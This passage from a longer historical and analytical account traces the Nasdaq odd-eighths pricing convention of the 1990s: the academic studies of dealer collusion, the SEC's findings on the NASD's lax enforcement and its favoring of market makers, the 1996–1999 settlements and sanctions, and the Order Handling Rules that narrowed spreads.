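He also reran Christie and Schultz's regression on 2,486 stocks. It correctly classified 87% of them as avoiding or using odd eighths, compared with 66% for a guess that every stock avoided them. Stocks with high prices, high volatility and low volume were the most likely to avoid odd eighths. This undercuts the original claim that economic characteristics could not account for the split. It does not rule out the convention, however. Traders testified that they chose their price steps according to the dealer spread, which depends partly on price and volatility, so a regression of this kind would succeed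 under either explanation.

Kandel and Marx (1997), in *Nasdaq market structure and spread patterns*, used a model to show that where prices move in fixed steps, competition among dealers does not necessarily bring spreads down to cost. In the same model, dealers can also coordinate on wider spreads by avoiding odd eighths. Barclay (1997), in *Bid-ask spreads and the avoidance of odd-eighth quotes on Nasdaq*, observed that Nasdaq's structure and collusion were not really rival explanations. A firm with a guaranteed supply of orders had a strong reason to retaliate against a competitor that narrowed the spread.

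Retaliation also answers part of the Roundtable's doubt. A new firm could register in two days, but it then needed other dealers to trade and share information with it. The SEC found that groups of cooperating dealers, whom some traders called "friendly competitors", were a significant obstacle to newcomers.

### Stocks that moved to another exchange

Barclay tested the cost explanation on 472 stocks that left Nasdaq for the New York or American exchange between 1983 and 1992. He measured the effective half-spread, the gap between a trade's price and the midpoint of the bid and ask. This is roughly the trading cost per share that a customer pays on each purchase or sale.

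| Dealers' quotes while on Nasdaq | Stocks | Average half-spread on Nasdaq | After the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no odd eighths | 239 | 25 cents | 7 cents |
| Odd and even eighths | 233 | 11 cents | 7 cents |

If the first group had been costlier to deal in, it should have stayed more expensive on its new exchange, but it did not. A general difference between the markets, such as how they charged commissions, could not easily explain the result either, because both groups made the same move and only one became much cheaper.

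Benston reexamined the question with 1,044 stocks and was not persuaded. He argued that including stocks whose Nasdaq spreads were already an eighth made the second group's improvement look too small, because those spreads could not narrow further. He traced the first group's larger percentage improvement to 21 thinly traded stocks with spreads of $1.50 or more. He also found no meaningful change in the pattern after May 1994, when the collusion had supposedly stopped.

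Barclay had partly answered the first objection. He looked separately at stocks whose spreads still averaged at least a quarter after the move, and so had room to fall further, and got similar results. Benston's last point assumes the convention ended all at once in May 1994, but about two-thirds of the market was still following it more than a year later. Benston's criticisms leave real doubt about how much the practice cost investors across all the stocks it affected.

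Neither man was disinterested. The investors suing the market makers had retained Barclay as a consultant. The NASD had engaged Benston in 1995 to review Christie and Schultz's work, although he wrote his later paper separately and without private funding. The *Journal of Financial Economics*, which had published Barclay's work, rejected Benston's paper.

In *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks*, Christie and Schultz (1999) studied 67 stocks in which dealers began using odd eighths and 58 in which dealers stopped. Many of these changes were complete within a day, and spreads changed dramatically with them. Godek had attributed such switches to changes in the stocks' economic characteristics. But a stock's volatility or trading volume does not usually settle at a new level in a day, so the speed of the switches is easier to explain if dealers were watching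 one another.

### The same dealers on Instinet

Market makers entered prices on Instinet, the private trading system, as well as on Nasdaq, so the SEC could compare how the same firms quoted the same stocks in both places. On Nasdaq, they used odd eighths less than 5% of the time in stocks with dealer spreads of 3/4 or more. On Instinet, from April through June 1994, they used odd and even eighths almost equally. Trade size does not explain the difference, since the average was about 1,600 shares on Instinet and 1,900 on Nasdaq, and the median was 1,000 on both.

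About 85% of the prices that market makers entered on Instinet were better than the best ones on Nasdaq. This partly explains the contrast, because when Nasdaq shows a bid of $20 and an ask of $20 1/4, the only better price in eighths is $20 1/8. But it also makes the evidence more damaging to the dealers' case, because they were willing to trade at $20 1/8 and kept that price off the screen that the public used.

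This refutes the idea that traders naturally preferred quarters, but it does not by itself rule out preference trading as the explanation. Instinet was anonymous, and a better price there did not change what dealers paid or charged their own customers, so a dealer acting alone might also have quoted more freely on Instinet.

Two other findings are harder to explain without a shared rule. One is the sharp line that the SEC found at a dealer spread of 3/4. Even the dealers who began to use odd eighths after May 1994 generally cut their dealer spreads below 3/4 first, so they were still following the convention. The other is the telephone calls in which dealers demanded that competitors withdraw better prices. Preference trading gives a dealer a reason to resent a competitor's better price, but demanding its withdrawal is an attempt to control someone else's prices.

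So the dealers did collude in the sense that Christie and Schultz meant, at least in many stocks and with varying degrees of participation. Nobody has shown that they all expressly agreed to do so. The Department of Justice, which settled its case, found no such agreement, and the SEC's findings were consistent with that. The SEC also said that similar pricing by competitors is not necessarily illegal on its own, but that a mutual understanding behind it, or harassment to enforce it, raised serious concerns. It thought the convention could harm investors whether or not anyone proved explicit collusion.

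### Why outsiders could find it

Christie and Schultz could find the pattern because the evidence was in the prices, and a computer could count the odd eighths without anyone having to judge what dealers intended. They could also compare those prices with prices on the New York and American exchanges. Without that comparison, the NASD could have said that the pattern was normal for stock prices.

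Timing also helped Christie and Schultz. They studied data from 1991, and according to Barclay, Nasdaq quotes from within the trading day were not available for the years before 1990. Even so, the NASD and many finance professors could have looked first. According to Vanderbilt University, Christie still marvels that it took two untenured academics to find the pattern.

The two professors' independence also mattered. Nasdaq could end its relationship with Vanderbilt's research center, but it had no contract that let it pay $1,000 to keep the study out of the *Journal of Finance*. The professors published with only a statistical pattern and an inference, while the NASD had kept better evidence to itself. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) credit the publicity around the study with launching the SEC and Justice Department investigations.

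The two economists had no way to learn who was making the calls or what the NASD's committees had heard about them. The SEC found out, partly by subpoenaing the dealers' tapes.

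## What investigators found inside the NASD, 1994 to 1996

The SEC's investigation took more than eighteen months. Its staff reviewed thousands of hours of subpoenaed recordings of traders' telephone lines and hundreds of thousands of pages of documents. They questioned under oath dozens of traders and NASD officials, employees and committee members. They also examined more than twenty market-making firms and obtained over a year of quote and trade records for all of Nasdaq.

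Besides the pricing convention, the inquiry covered newspaper stories that dealers refused to trade at their own quotes and reported trades late to hide them. It also covered allegations by some member firms that the NASD singled them out because its market makers disliked the way they traded.

### What dealers arranged by telephone

On June 22, 1994, three market makers passed 20,000 shares of PXRE Corp. from one customer to another in four trades. Dealers had 90 seconds to report a trade to the market, and had to put a special mark on any report that came later. The third dealer did not want its customer to see the earlier trades, so it asked the second to hold back its report and to get the first to do the same. The SEC reconstructed what happened:

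| Trade | Price | Time of trade (approx.) | Time reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling customer to dealer 1 | $24 1/2 | 12:15 | 12:25:01 |
| Dealer 1 to dealer 2 | $24 9/16 | 12:18 | 12:28:00 |
| Dealer 2 to dealer 3 | $24 19/32 | 12:23 | 1:26:12 |
| Dealer 3 to buying customer | $24 11/16 | 12:24 | 12:24:51 |

The buyer paid $3,750 more than the seller received, and the last trade appeared first in the public record. None of the late reports was marked as late. The plan to delay the reports partly failed because the first dealer had agreed to wait only ten minutes. When the first dealer's reports appeared, the third dealer worried aloud that the customer would "start jumping up and down".

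In a call five days earlier, one dealer had asked another to lower its bid for AES Corp. from $18 1/4 to $18. The caller then bought 8,000 shares at $18, which cost the seller $2,000. Dealers also told each other the size of their customers' orders, and sometimes who the customers were. Some still called this kind of help "holding hands", the phrase the SEC's staff had heard in the early 1960s.

Detection of these arrangements failed at the first stage because no clear signal of them reached the regulator. A bid lowered as a favor looks the same in the data as any other lowered bid. The SEC needed the tapes to tell them apart. The NASD had known of the practice since 1963 but had not looked for it.

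### Late trade reports

Late trade reports were common even when no one had arranged the delay. From February to December 1994, dealers reported at least 3.6% of Nasdaq trades late, more than a million trades. On the New York Stock Exchange the figure was 0.09%. The SEC also sampled inter-dealer trades not marked late and found that 6.7% of them had been reported late too.

Differences in equipment explain some of the gap between the two markets. The exchange ran the reporting equipment on its own floor, while each Nasdaq firm had to run its own. Faulty systems at several firms raised the rate of late reports for the smallest trades, and that rate halved in February 1995 once the firms had fixed them. But faulty systems poorly explain why larger trades were reported late more often. In the unmarked sample, 4.6% of trades of 501 to 1,000 shares were reported late, compared with 11.7% of trades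 of 10,000 shares or more. News of a big trade can move a stock's price, so a dealer gains more by delaying the report, and traders admitted under oath that they sometimes did so on purpose.

The NASD had the same data. It periodically produced a list of all trades marked late but did not review it regularly. Its examiners looked only for trades more than two minutes late, although the limit was 90 seconds, and their samples were too small to reveal a pattern at any one firm. In its 1992/1993 business plan, the Market Surveillance Department had listed its lack of adequate reports on late trades as a weakness.

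The cases that did go further usually ended in a letter. Between July 1990 and June 1994 the NASD imposed sanctions in 367 trade-reporting cases, and only 34 of them included a fine. Twenty of those fines were $500 or less, although the NASD's guidelines set a minimum of $1,000. In one recorded call, an NASD supervisor told a trader to change the reported time of a trade so that the trade would no longer appear to have occurred during a trading halt.

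### Quotes that dealers would not honor

The firm quote rule requires a market maker to trade at the prices it displays, up to the number of shares it displays. The Special Study had reported thirty years earlier that dealers often backed away from their quotes, but the NASD still ran no automated checks. It acted only on complaints, which firms had to make in writing. On many exchanges, an official could make a specialist fill the order on the spot, but a firm that complained to the NASD might wait months, and it did not get its trade even if it won. In 1993 the NASD received 41 such complaints.

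In 1994 the NASD received more than 4,700 complaints. The temporary rules of that January had restricted automatic trading through SOES, so firms that relied on it began sending orders through SelectNet, where a dealer could decline or ignore them. Three firms filed most of the complaints, and they and the market makers disliked each other, so the total alone does not show how often dealers broke the rule. Still, the increase suggests that the 41 complaints in 1993 were a poor measure of how well dealers had been behaving.

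In March 1994 a subcommittee of the NASD's Market Surveillance Committee approved criteria for sorting the complaints. The NASD did not publish the criteria, and the SEC found that several of them contradicted the firm quote rule. The rule excuses a dealer who is in the middle of another trade when an order arrives. The NASD accepted this excuse from any dealer who had reported a trade and changed its quote within two minutes of the order. It also accepted SOES trades made up to thirty seconds after the order, although SOES trades were instantaneous and so could not have been under way when the order arrived.

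The NASD also dismissed a complaint if the complaining firm had canceled its order in less than three minutes, even if the dealer had already moved its quote away. But staff sometimes excused dealers who missed their own two-minute limit by a few seconds.

These criteria eliminated most of the complaints. The SEC reviewed 1,616 complaints against sixteen market makers and found that the NASD had wrongly dropped 105 of them even by its own standards. The staff had failed to forward 76, and the subcommittee had dismissed the other 29. The 105 complaints were about 6.5% of the sample, but that figure is a minimum because it excludes complaints that were valid under the actual rule but failed the NASD's stricter test.

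The NASD received thousands of signals but filtered most of them out at the second stage, before they could become disciplinary cases. It also weakened the fourth stage by counting several violations as one. Its guidelines called for a warning letter for a first violation within twelve months, a $1,000 fine for a third and a $5,000 fine for a fifth, so this practice kept firms' penalties low.

### Committees that could say no

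Staff in a regional office needed a district committee's permission to bring a formal case, and staff in the Market Surveillance department needed permission from the Market Surveillance Committee. A firm that lost could appeal inside the NASD and then to the SEC, but the staff could not appeal a decision that went against them. The Market Surveillance Committee kept such poor records that the SEC often could not tell why the committee had refused to act.

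Between 1987 and 1994, 36 of that committee's 39 members worked for firms that made markets, as did 39 of the 49 members of the Trading Committee, which developed and recommended trading rules. The market makers' trade associations were also well represented. Of the 61 people who had been officers, directors or governors of the national Security Traders Association or its New York affiliate between 1988 and 1994, 29 also served on important NASD boards or committees, 24 of them while they held their association positions.

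None of this proves that the committees decided unfairly, and their members needed some trading experience to judge cases. A complaint from Domestic Securities better illustrates how the system worked. On June 6, 1994, the firm wrote to the Market Surveillance Department that it had narrowed the spread in Intel from a quarter to an eighth, and that another market maker had immediately sent it a SelectNet message reading "Pathetic".

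The department sent the other firm a form letter asking for an explanation. The firm replied that Domestic had refused to trade with it. The NASD's records showed that Domestic had bought 1,000 shares of Intel from the firm, but the NASD closed the matter without further investigation. It reopened the case only after the Los Angeles Times reported that October on this and other incidents.

Staff then spoke to three market makers, who all said they had been annoyed that Domestic would not trade more than the 1,000 shares the rules required. In January 1995 the subcommittee was reluctant to punish anyone, on the ground that traders often made such remarks. Staff urged the subcommittee to take the matter seriously, given the lawsuits and government investigations. The committee gave the dealer who had sent the message a warning letter, the lightest sanction available, and dismissed the other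 two matters. Those two dealers had made their remarks by telephone, a distinction staff had told the subcommittee was not meaningful.

In 1992 senior managers had dropped the question of peer pressure because they had no specific incident. Domestic's written complaint gave them one, but it nearly failed at the second stage and achieved very little at the third and fourth. The committee had some legal ground for caution because, as the SEC Historical Society points out, avoiding odd eighths did not violate any particular NASD rule. But intimidating a firm for narrowing its spread did break the rules, as an NASD officer had told the traders at Bear Stearns less than two weeks before Domestic complained.

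### The firms the NASD did pursue

The NASD was far more energetic when market makers complained. They complained mainly about SOES firms, brokers that specialized in fast trading against dealers' outdated quotes, and called them "SOES bandits". Their grievance was real, since they lost money on these trades and could not refuse them. The firms answered that they needed automatic trading because dealers backed away from their telephone orders.

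Market makers proposed restrictions on SOES, often through their trade associations, and the NASD turned them into rules. In July 1988 the Security Traders Association asked the NASD to count orders in certain accounts as a single order, which would put many of them over the size limit. The NASD adopted the suggestion in less than a month. Later rules barred "professional" trading accounts from SOES. At the June 1990 meeting where it left the dealers' "ethic" to the trade association, the Trading Committee also discussed how to define excessive trading and preferred a standard of "you know it when you see it".

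The NASD set up a telephone line for complaints about SOES trades and logged hundreds of them. It examined SOES firms every year, and from 1993 it kept a list of them. It also ran coordinated examinations, or sweeps. Staff timed the first sweep for the start of the Gulf War in January 1991, when they thought the market might fall sharply. They examined five firms and found no breach of the SOES rules. They also found signs that some market makers were backing away from their quotes, but the NASD never investigated this.

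In June 1994, the same month Domestic's complaint got a form letter, a market maker complained to senior Nasdaq officers about a run of SOES trades in one stock. Examiners went to the SOES firm that day, and the NASD canceled all the trades. The NASD did not conduct similar sweeps of market makers for late reports or broken quotes. Its Market Surveillance Department had databases that could have identified the worst offenders, but did not use them to do so.

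Market makers could also escape penalties that were supposed to be automatic. A dealer that failed to renew its quote within five minutes of using up its SOES obligation faced a twenty-day suspension in that stock. Until 1995, staff in the operations department waived the suspension for anyone who asked. On one tape, a clerk reinstates a trader in Apple stock and then says "we're not supposed to be doing this". The NASD kept no proper record of the waivers, so it could not tell which firms relied on them.

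The New York district committee also looked closely at new applicants who seemed likely to trade heavily through SOES. In November 1993 the staff drafted a guideline that would have refused membership to firms whose owners or principal officers had recently worked for a "known SOES activist" and wanted to become SOES activists themselves. An NASD lawyer advised that this went beyond the bylaws, and the district director did not authorize it. But the supervisor who handled applications received a copy without the lawyer's advice and applied it. Some applicants suffered long delays, and at least one gave up. Others had to accept limits on their use of SOES or a complete ban. Since SOES firms filed most of the complaints about broken quotes in 1994, keeping such firms out reduced the number of members likely to report market makers.

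The NASD had by then adopted "customer service" as a principle for all its work, including discipline. Managers asked member firms to rate individual examiners. In 1992 the NASD brought an emergency case against a SOES firm, one of only two such proceedings in its history. A senior executive congratulated the staff, writing that there was "no better service quality we could have provided to our market maker customers", and mentioned individual investors after the market makers.

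The SEC objected to the imbalance in the NASD's enforcement. It took no position on whether the cases against SOES firms were justified, and some of those firms may well have broken the rules.

### Cases against the larger firms

The SEC counted the formal cases the NASD brought under three market rules against firms that also belonged to the New York Stock Exchange, a group that included the industry's larger firms.

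| Rule | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backing away | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Excess spread | 4 | 17 | 19 | 65 | 44 |
| Trade reporting | 9 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 16 |

In 1995 the NASD brought more than twice as many backing-away cases as in the previous four years combined, and trade-reporting cases rose from 3 to 16. The SEC concluded that the NASD had made these rules a priority after learning that the SEC was concerned about them. The numbers are small, but an increase in misconduct is unlikely to explain the rise. The number of trade-reporting cases was a poor measure of compliance, since it fell to its lowest point in 1994, when more than a million reports were late, and rose in 1995, when the share of late reports dropped to 1.9%.

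Excess spread cases rose earlier, from 4 to 17 in 1992, when the NASD made narrower spreads a corporate goal, and to 65 in 1994, when the width of Nasdaq spreads had become a public controversy. These cases did not threaten the pricing convention, because dealers could follow it without breaking the excess spread rule.

The NASD's concern for its reputation could also have kept unfavorable research from investors and the SEC. A research contract let the NASD block publication of a study of trading costs by paying $1,000. The SEC did not report that the NASD ever paid.

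### The Rudman Committee's diagnosis

In November 1994, the NASD commissioned its own review from a seven-member committee led by Warren Rudman, a former US senator. The committee interviewed nearly 200 people, including some of the NASD's fiercest critics, and had access to minutes going back at least five years (NASD Select Committee on Structure and Governance, 1995). But the NASD's board had chosen the committee's members, and the committee's charter excluded the matters under federal investigation.

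The committee concluded that the NASD had done its job "professionally and reasonably", according to the NASD's *Rudman Committee Releases Summary Of Conclusions And Recommendations* (1995). It also rejected the claim that market makers controlled the organization. Eleven months later the SEC (1996) announced that market makers had unduly influenced the NASD's rules, enforcement and admissions. The SEC's conclusion deserves more weight because the SEC had the tapes and had checked the complaint files case by case. The committee could not look into the pricing convention, so it was badly placed to judge how far the NASD had favored the dealers who followed it.

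The two largely agreed on the NASD's structure. The Rudman Committee found that an organization designed for the small over-the-counter markets of an earlier era was now running the country's second largest stock market, and that this had blurred the line between regulating dealers and overseeing Nasdaq. The NASD's board was poorly suited to controlling the market, so the Trading Committee, which was "quite literally, a traders' committee", had taken on that role.

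The Rudman Committee recommended moving regulation and the market into separate subsidiaries, with public members holding half the seats on each board. It opposed separating Nasdaq from the NASD entirely, partly because the market might lose industry expertise (Los Angeles Times, 1995). It also noted that the New York and American exchanges regulated markets they owned, and said only Congress and the SEC could decide whether to change that. When the NASD settled in August 1996, it called both reviews "extremely constructive" (NASD, 1996).

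### The SEC's share of the responsibility

The SEC acknowledged in its report that "it too has responsibility for overseeing the market". It had approved the NASD's restrictions on SOES between 1988 and 1993, deferring to the NASD's knowledge of the market and relying on predictions of harm without testing them against trading data. In 1993 a federal appeals court questioned this approach and sent one set of rules back. The SEC found the NASD's next study inconclusive and approved the temporary rules of January 1994 for only one year. In 1995 it let the smaller order limit expire because the NASD had not shown that the rules narrowed spreads.

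The SEC wrote much less about why its own inspections had not found the late reports and broken quotes sooner. The NASD settled, so no court tested the SEC's findings about the NASD. The Justice Department's separate investigation supports the findings on the pricing convention, but those on the handling of complaints and membership applications rest mainly on the SEC's own work.

The SEC had difficulty overseeing the NASD partly because it depended on the NASD for information. In December 1994 the NASD told the SEC that spreads had narrowed after the temporary SOES rules were introduced, although an NASD officer had told traders the opposite in May. SEC staff saw drafts of the public notice on broken quotes, but didn't learn all the criteria for sorting complaints until after they began an inspection in July 1994. In 1991 the SEC had approved a fifteen-second pause between SOES trades with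 the same dealer, on condition that the NASD ask before changing it. The NASD set the pause at twenty seconds without asking, and SEC staff discovered this during the investigation.

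## Penalties and reforms, 1996 to 1999, and what they changed

On July 17, 1996, three weeks before the SEC published its findings, the Department of Justice sued twenty-four Nasdaq market makers for price fixing and settled with them the same day. Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley were among them. The firms did not admit wrongdoing. They also paid nothing, because the law did not let the department collect damages or fines in such a case. According to the department's *Justice Department Charges 24 Major Nasdaq Securities Firms with Fixing Transaction Costs* (1996), the settlement still gave the department everything it could have expected to win at trial. The large payments came later, mostly from lawsuits by investors.

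| Action | Against | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department settlement, July 1996 | 24 firms | None |
| SEC order, August 1996 | The NASD | No fine, but $100 million in extra spending on regulation over five years |
| Investors' class action, approved 1998 | 37 firms | $1.027 billion |
| SEC sanctions, January 1999 | 28 firms and 51 individuals | $26.3 million in penalties and $0.8 million in returned gains |

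### Recording the traders

The settlement barred the firms from agreeing with other market makers on quotes or spreads, or on following the pricing convention. They also could not harass a competitor, or refuse to trade with it, for narrowing a spread. But each firm could still set its own quotes, and under the Department of Justice's order parallel conduct alone could not prove a violation. If every dealer had kept avoiding odd eighths without discussing it, none would have broken the order, so the department needed to know what dealers were telling each other to enforce it.

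The settlement was the first in an antitrust case to make firms record their staff. At each firm, an antitrust compliance officer had to record and listen to at least 3.5% of "trader hours" (the number of traders multiplied by the hours Nasdaq was open), but was not required to do more than 70 hours a week. In a week of five trading sessions of six and a half hours, a firm with about 62 traders reached that cap, and a firm with 100 traders had to monitor only about 2.2% of its trader hours. Traders knew about the recording system but not when anyone was using it.

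A sample of this size will probably miss any single call, but it is much better at catching a habit. Suppose a trader makes one abusive call a week and the officer samples 3.5% of calls at random. The chance of hearing at least one of those calls in 50 weeks is

1 − (1 − 0.035)^50 ≈ 0.83.

For a trader who makes only two such calls a year, the chance is about 7%. The SEC had found that the threat of harassment was usually enough to make firms conform, so even rare calls could do damage.

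The compliance officer worked for the firm, which was a weakness, but the department could check the officer's work. The officer had to hand over any suspicious recording within ten business days and report every quarter on whom the firm had recorded and when. Government lawyers could arrive unannounced and listen to live calls out of the traders' sight. After a complaint, they could also have the firm record a particular trader without telling him. A trader who knowingly broke the order risked jail for contempt of court.

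Firms could erase the tapes after thirty days, and investors could not use them as evidence in their own lawsuits. The ban on using the tapes as evidence protected the firms from the kind of lawsuit that would soon cost them a billion dollars.

### The SEC's order against the NASD

The SEC had censured self-regulators before, including the Philadelphia and Boston exchanges in 1980 and the Chicago Board Options Exchange in 1989. The Chicago exchange had failed to enforce some of its rules despite what the SEC called compelling circumstantial evidence. Such actions were rare before 1975, because the SEC could generally do little except end a self-regulator's registration or use its own rulemaking powers.

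The SEC's order of August 8, 1996 censured the NASD and imposed fourteen undertakings, most due within a year. The most important one gave NASD staff, rather than members, "sole discretion as to what matters to investigate and prosecute". The district committees and the Market Surveillance Committee lost their veto over cases, and the district committees also lost their role in membership applications. Staff could still ask traders for technical advice, but only on the staff's own initiative.

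Members kept more influence over the disciplinary hearings that followed. Professional hearing officers, who had to be experienced lawyers, would preside, but people from the industry would still hold a majority on each panel because the SEC wanted to keep their knowledge of the market. A committee could no longer stop a case against a large dealer before it began, but people from the dealer's own industry could still outvote the hearing officer.

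Public and other non-industry members had to fill at least half the seats on the NASD's board, on the boards of its regulatory subsidiaries and on six committees, including the Market Surveillance Committee, which people from market-making firms had dominated. The NASD also had to set up an internal audit staff that reported to a board committee chaired by a public member. The SEC expected these auditors to open inquiries into possible anticompetitive practices without waiting for a complaint. An outside consultant would report on the NASD's progress after six months and then once a year for three years.

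Several undertakings were meant to give the NASD better evidence. Within two years it had to build an audit trail that followed every order from the customer's first contact with a firm until the order was filled or abandoned, using clocks synchronized across the market. This record would have shown the true sequence of the four PXRE trades that dealers reported out of order in June 1994, but not the telephone calls in which the dealers arranged the delay.

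The NASD also had to handle complaints about dealers who did not honor their quotes during the trading day, so that a firm with a valid complaint got its trade at once. This gave firms a reason to complain, which the old system had not done. Other undertakings required the NASD to propose an explicit ban on coordinating quotes and retaliating against competitors, and to repeal or rewrite the excess spread rule.

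The SEC did not fine the NASD, because the NASD had promised to spend an extra $100 million over five years on surveillance, enforcement and internal audit. That is an average of $20 million a year, less than half of what the NASD and Nasdaq had spent on marketing in 1994. The Spokesman-Review reported that the money would come from trading fees and assessments on brokerage firms, and that the SEC had apparently decided not to charge any NASD officials individually.

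### Splitting the regulator from the market

The NASD had started to reorganize before the censure, largely as the Rudman Committee had recommended. In January 1996 it created a subsidiary called NASD Regulation to police its members, while another subsidiary, the Nasdaq Stock Market, ran the trading system. The SEC temporarily approved this division of responsibilities in April, in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Notice of Filing and Order Granting Temporary Accelerated Approval* (1996). People from outside the industry held half the seats on each subsidiary's board and a majority on the parent's. Mary Schapiro, a former SEC commissioner, took charge of NASD Regulation.

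Separating NASD Regulation from Nasdaq addressed the NASD's habit of treating wide spreads as a business problem, since NASD Regulation did not have to win listings. The August order made NASD Regulation responsible for discipline and guaranteed it full access to Nasdaq's records. But the NASD still owned both companies, and the firms NASD Regulation supervised still funded it.

### A billion dollars from the dealers

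Investors had begun suing the market makers in May 1994, more than two years before either government agency brought a case. The firms planned to argue that regulation by the NASD and the SEC displaced the antitrust laws. If a court had agreed, the NASD's authority over its members would have protected them from a lawsuit over conduct the NASD had declined to investigate. The investors' lawyers argued against this to senior SEC staff, who decided not to support the firms' argument, and the firms dropped it.

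This account comes from Kaplan (2001), in *Antitrust as a Public-Private Partnership*. Kaplan was one of the investors' lead lawyers and gives his side much of the credit for the government's cases. He writes that the Justice Department first assigned the matter to a junior lawyer who meant to close it, and that the investors' lawyers kept it open by supplying evidence. The department's 1996 announcement dates its investigation to the summer of 1994, soon after Christie and Schultz's study, and does not mention the lawsuits.

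He also says that firms routinely recorded over the tapes, and that the investors' lawyers obtained a court order to stop this long before any government subpoena. Without that order, much of the evidence of harassment and coordinated quotes would probably have disappeared.

The lawyers also tested the convention by arranging for a few independent-minded market makers to narrow their spreads and monitoring the calls that followed. Within days, a similar test could have given the NASD's managers the specific incidents they had lacked in 1992.

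Damages were harder to calculate because the convention typically moved only one of the two prices, the bid or the ask, by an eighth. The firms argued that a court would have to examine millions of trades individually to decide whether the buyer or the seller had lost. The investors' economists answered with the effective half-spread, the measure Barclay used in his study of stocks that left Nasdaq. Suppose the market would have been $20 1/8 to $20 1/4 without the convention but was $20 to $20 1/4 with it. The half-spread rises from 6.25 cents to 12.5 cents, so the method assigns a loss of 6.25 cents a share to an investor who bought or sold, and the court doesn't have to decide which quote was wrong. In November 1996 the court let the case go ahead for more than a million individual investors who had traded the 1,659 affected stocks. After further argument, it added tens of thousands of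 institutional investors in 1997.

The first firm settled in April 1997. The investors' lawyers told the others that each later settlement would cost more per percentage point of market share. Thirty firms settled together that December, bringing the total to $1.01 billion, including $98.9 million from six earlier settlements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *30 Brokerages Agree to Pay $1 Billion to Settle Class-Action Suit*. CBS News' *$1B Nasdaq Settlement OK'd* reported that the judge approved the final deal with 37 firms the next year, and that the firms denied any wrongdoing.

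The settlement was the largest in a civil antitrust case up to that time. PLANSPONSOR's *NASDAQ Settlement Checks Are In the Mail* (2000) put the number of claimants at about 1,249,500, which works out to about $820 each before legal costs. The average is a poor guide to what a typical small investor received, since the claimants included large institutions. The total is what the firms would pay to avoid a trial, not an estimate of what the convention cost investors. Benston's criticisms of the spread studies still apply to any attempt to measure that harm.

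### The 1999 sanctions

The SEC concluded its case against the firms on January 11, 1999, when it penalized 28 of them and suspended or barred 51 individuals, mostly traders. They settled without admitting or denying the charges and paid about $27 million in total, less than 3% of the class-action settlement.

All of this concerned conduct in 1994. The SEC (1999) listed violations that included coordinating quotes, deliberately delaying trade reports and refusing to honor quotes. It did not list following the pricing convention as a violation. In one case, traders at four firms worked together for several months to move the price of DSP Group's stock, pushing it down when PaineWebber or Cowen wanted to buy from customers and up when either wanted to sell.

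Most of the firms had no procedures for checking whether their traders were coordinating quotes with competitors. Some left most of the supervision to the head Nasdaq trader, who in some cases was breaking the rules himself. As at the NASD, the people who understood the trading also decided whether anyone should look into it. The SEC ordered independent consultants to review procedures at 22 firms. A trade-press article, *SEC Settles Nasdaq Price-Fixing Case; Cites Broad Supervisory Failures*, complained that top executives were "off the hook" even where supervision had almost completely collapsed.

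### Putting better prices on the screen

The SEC wrote in its 1996 report that "comprehensive and lasting relief" required changes to how Nasdaq worked, as well as new boards and committees. On August 28, 1996, less than three weeks after it censured the NASD, the SEC adopted two such changes, known as the Order Handling Rules.

The first rule, the display rule, covered limit orders, in which a customer names the highest price he will pay or the lowest he will accept. Dealers previously did not have to show these orders to the public. Nasdaq's small-order system, SOES, stored limit orders that it could not fill immediately but never displayed them or counted them in the best bid and ask. The rule required a market maker that received a limit order at a better price than its own quote to show it, fill it, or send it to a dealer or system that would display or fill it. The rule exempted very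 large orders and orders from customers who did not want them shown.

The SEC (1997) gave an example of a market maker bidding $20 and asking $20 1/4, for 1,000 shares each way. A customer offers to buy 100 shares at $20 1/8. If the dealer displays the order, its quote becomes $20 1/8 to $20 1/4, and if no other dealer was already quoting a better price, the inside spread falls from 25 cents to 12.5 cents. Angry telephone calls from other dealers have much less force here, because the spread narrowed on a customer's order rather than a dealer's decision to undercut the others, and the customer does not depend on other dealers for orders or favors.

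The second change dealt with private trading systems such as Instinet, where market makers had quoted odd eighths that they kept off Nasdaq. A dealer who entered a better price on one of these systems now had to make it public. The dealer could either change its Nasdaq quote or use a private system that sent its best prices to the public screen and let outside brokers trade at them. Simaan and colleagues call the inclusion of these prices in the public quotes the most significant of the changes.

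### What brought spreads down

*Effects of market reform on the trading costs and depths of Nasdaq stocks* (Barclay, Christie and colleagues, 1999) measured trading costs and depth (the number of shares available at the quoted prices) as the rules took effect. It found that both quoted spreads and effective spreads, which matter more to investors, fell sharply.

So many things changed between 1996 and 1999 that a simple comparison of spreads before and after could not show which of them was responsible. The way the SEC introduced the rules helps to separate them:

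| Reform | What it changed | Where and when it applied |
|---|---|---|
| Staff control of cases, public board seats, hearing officers | Who decides | Across the NASD, due by August 1997 |
| Audit trail | What the regulator can see | Across the market, due by August 1998 |
| Taped telephone calls | What firms and the Justice Department can hear | 24 firms, after the court entered the order |
| Order Handling Rules | What investors can see, and what it pays dealers to do | 50 Nasdaq stocks on January 20, 1997, then the rest in stages |

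The first 50 stocks came from the thousand most active on Nasdaq. The SEC's schedule extended the rule on private prices to another 100 stocks in early February, 850 more at the end of that month and the rest on March 28. The display rule was to cover every Nasdaq stock by late August.

New committee members or a fear of lawsuits should have affected all these stocks at about the same time. If spreads fell in the first 50 stocks when the rules began to apply to them, and in the others only when they were added, the rules are the most likely cause. The audit trail cannot explain a fall in early 1997, because the NASD had until 1998 to build it.

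The test has some flaws. Nasdaq picked the first 50 stocks, and results for heavily traded companies may not hold for small ones. Those 50 stocks were also part of a three-month trial that let market makers quote as few as 100 shares, down from the 1,000 most had been required to quote. A dealer who risks less at each price can quote a better one, so part of the narrowing may have come from the trial. Depth is worth measuring along with spreads, because a narrower spread is worth less to someone who can buy only 100 shares at the better price. Comparisons that extend past June 1997 also pick up the effect of smaller price steps, because Nasdaq cut its minimum step from an eighth to a sixteenth for most stocks that month.

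Two of the five researchers, Barclay and Schultz, had worked for the investors suing the dealers. Christie had turned down offers from both sides, according to Kaplan. But the five researchers' finding does not depend on whether the dealers had colluded, since the rules could have narrowed spreads either way.

Some of the improvement came in 1994 and 1995, before any of these reforms, under pressure from publicity, lawsuits and government investigations. Member committees still controlled the NASD's disciplinary cases at the time.

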